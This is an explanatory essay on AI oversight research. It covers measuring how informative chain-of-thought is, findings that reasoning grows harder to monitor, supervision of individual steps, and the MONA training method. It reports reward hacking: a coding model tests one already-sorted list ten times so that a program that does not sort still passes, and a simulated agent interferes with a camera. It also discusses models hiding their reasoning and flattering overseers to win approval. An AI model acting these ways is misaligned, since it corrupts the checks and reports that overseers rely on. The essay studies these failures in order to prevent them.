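Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a reward that depends on what the reasoning reveals and not on whether a judge likes it. They reward reasoning for how much information it gives about the model's own output, measured as

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here *C* is the reasoning and *Y* is the output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning, and H(Y | C) is the average uncertainty left after reading it. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, so H(Y) is one bit. If the model writes the same empty phrases either way, its reasoning gives no information about the answer. If a reader can predict the answer from the reasoning 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning gives about 0.53 bits of information.

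Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons, and monitorability improved in all three. It also improved in models whose reasoning nobody had degraded. But predicting an answer is easier than understanding it. Reasoning that announces the answer in its last line gives a reader all the information the formula requires, and perhaps none about why the model chose that answer. The formula also doesn't require the reasoning to be readable by a person.

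### Losing readable reasoning without grading it

Developers can make a model's reasoning less informative even without rewarding the reasoning itself. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues studied how a model's architecture, initial training on text, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models affect two indirect measures of monitorability.

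One was how well a model can reason without writing anything down. If it can solve a problem that way, what it writes may leave out the steps that led to the answer. The other was controllability, or how well a model can change its written reasoning when told to. A model that can't do this on request may also be unable to hide what it is thinking.

Models with lower perplexity after initial training reasoned better without writing out their reasoning. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Some architectural changes also improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and model-written data could increase controllability. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor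 through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

Lower perplexity is a standard goal of initial training. A developer can therefore do that stage well by its usual measure, never grade any reasoning, and still produce a model whose reasoning reveals less. In the post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence of this connection and asks all the leading developers to publish figures for their own models.

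An earlier and more reassuring finding from OpenAI was that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning. In two families of open models, controllability rose somewhat with size but fell quickly as models received more training after the initial stage or had longer to think. This is hard to reconcile with the later finding that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, unless the effect depends on the kind of training.

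Tests of newer models fit the pessimistic conclusion better. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's own report on its Astra model, whose reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

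### Approving a step before anyone sees the result

Someone who understands a proposed step can also approve or reject it before knowing its outcome. In Ought's 2022 argument for supervising steps, Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that people often trust work because they understand how it is done. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood the plan and the parts, even though they had no long record of similar telescopes to learn from.

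They apply the same idea to an AI system that advises a business. Developers could train it on returns and other long-term results, so it learns to recommend actions that look good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor in advance, and give the supervisor AI tools to examine each proposal thoroughly.

Their safety argument is that any measure of long-term results is a substitute for what people want, and may not distinguish good results from ones that only seem good. More capable systems are better at raising the measure. If tampering with a sensor or corrupting an institution is easier than doing the job, a system trained on the measure will eventually do that instead. Training each part for a role that people understand doesn't reward such behavior, because nobody adjusts the parts to raise the final measure.

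Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that past results count against their approach. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole replaced more structured ones and did much better. They hope that an advanced system of understandable parts could preserve its structure by having one part reject any change that would make another part's role less clear. A commenter asked why the people running the system would include such a part when they were under strong pressure to improve results. The commenter thought modular systems were more likely to succeed by being cheaper, since developers could reuse one general vision component in many products. Another comment suggested that people should spend their limited time on specifying the desired outcome better.

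Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned approval in advance into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximize its immediate reward plus the expected rewards from everything that follows. MONA maximizes only

r = rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for the step and rᴬ is an overseer's forecast of how much the step will help later on. The overseer can think as far ahead as they like, but can't use what actually happened afterwards.

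The forecast resembles the extra reward in potential-based shaping, except that MONA deliberately leaves out the later rewards that would cancel it. If the overseer overrates polished drafts, the model will keep writing them. But the model gains nothing by using an early step to set up a high score at a later one, unless the overseer approves of the early step for its own reasons. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the immediate result of its action, the reward for that action, and the overseer's approval, but not later situations or rewards.

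### A model that writes its own tests

In the main programming experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved simple problems in two stages. It first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the output a correct program should give. Then it wrote the program, and its score was the share of its own tests that the program passed. The researchers trained it on 649 problems and kept another 500 for evaluation.

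A separate copy of the model graded the tests. A test got 1 point if its input was valid and its output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 if neither was. The grader ignored whether the ten tests covered the whole problem. The average grade counted a tenth as much as the program's score.

Suppose the model can either write ten varied tests, seven of which its program will pass, or repeat one easy test ten times, which its program will always pass. All the tests are valid and correct. Apart from some small penalties, the model gets the following credit for writing the tests.

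| Tests | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ten varied tests | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 | 0.1 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests because they make the next stage easier. MONA gives easy and varied tests the same credit, so it doesn't encourage varied tests either and relies on the model's existing tendency to write reasonable ones. An overseer who also considered coverage would give a better signal.

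After 300 to 400 rounds of training, both methods had improved the programs. After about 500, the model with ordinary training was typically repeating one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list of numbers, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program passed every test by returning the list unchanged. The researchers deducted 0.002 points per character, so this program, which was eight characters shorter than one that sorts, lost 0.016 fewer points. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list.

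Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training scored higher on the models' own tests, while MONA scored higher on high-quality tests that the models never saw. The score on the final product therefore ranked the methods in the wrong order, because an earlier stage had changed what that score measured.

The experiment was somewhat artificial. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They think this affected its learning in subtle ways. Another experiment, in which two models bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the models to coordinate who would win each auction, but the models didn't settle into doing so, so MONA had nothing to prevent.

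### What if the overseer can't see why a step is good?

In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players found baffling and took for a blunder, but later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a program trained with MONA would be very unlikely to have learned that move, because no overseer would have approved it. Berg's experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond genius, since people ranked some of their own best ideas second.

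Farquhar and colleagues reply that Go has a perfect score, because the rules determine who won. When a score may be faulty, a baffling step could be a discovery or a way of exploiting the fault, and people may be unable to tell which. The researchers accept worse measured performance to avoid such exploitation. They did not think this trade-off was worthwhile for the systems of early 2025, and recommended better monitoring instead. They proposed MONA for much more capable systems, and for special cases in which even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable.

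In theory, MONA need not reduce performance. If the overseer's forecasts exactly matched the results of the best possible policy, training with MONA would produce that policy. If they matched the results an expert would get after each step, MONA would do at least as well as the expert. Real forecasts contain errors, so the researchers tested their effect in a simple simulation. A program pushed boxes around a grid of 16 squares and earned 1 point for each box that went into a hole, minus 0.01 per move. The designers wanted it to push in only one box, but it could get points for a second by interfering with the camera that watched the hole.

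With accurate forecasts and only one move of lookahead, the program did what the designers wanted. The further ahead it looked, the more often it interfered with the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the forecasts, the program had to look further ahead to do the job well. Even with large errors, they found a setting at which it usually did the job and left the camera alone.

Looking further ahead can lower an agent's score. Farquhar and colleagues constructed an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91. A short-sighted agent can therefore arrive by accident at a good long-term strategy or a harmful one, and MONA doesn't guarantee that it will avoid the harmful one. Farquhar and colleagues think such accidents are much less dangerous than deliberate optimization.

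A model can also manipulate the approval itself. MONA removes the incentive to set up a trick over several steps, but a model can still win more approval than it deserves in a single step, such as by telling people what they want to hear. In the programming experiment, the model could have written a program that simply stored the ten expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues argue that tricks within one step are often easier to detect, and advise developers to make steps no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. Letting a model explain an unusual step could help the overseer see its value, but could also let the model persuade the overseer to approve a bad one.

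A developer might try to improve the forecasts by letting a model finish the task from each proposed step and using the final score, much as *Math-Shepherd* does with reasoning steps. When Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this in another experiment, tricks that took several steps came back. A more accurate forecast of a faulty score includes the fault, so the overseer has to judge whether a plan makes sense, not only what it will score.

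An overseer who consults better forecasters may still not learn why a step will succeed. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could consult a prediction market, in which people bet on how well a step will turn out. But traders who noticed that a step would get a high score by a trick could bet on the score without mentioning the trick, and the overseer would then approve the step.
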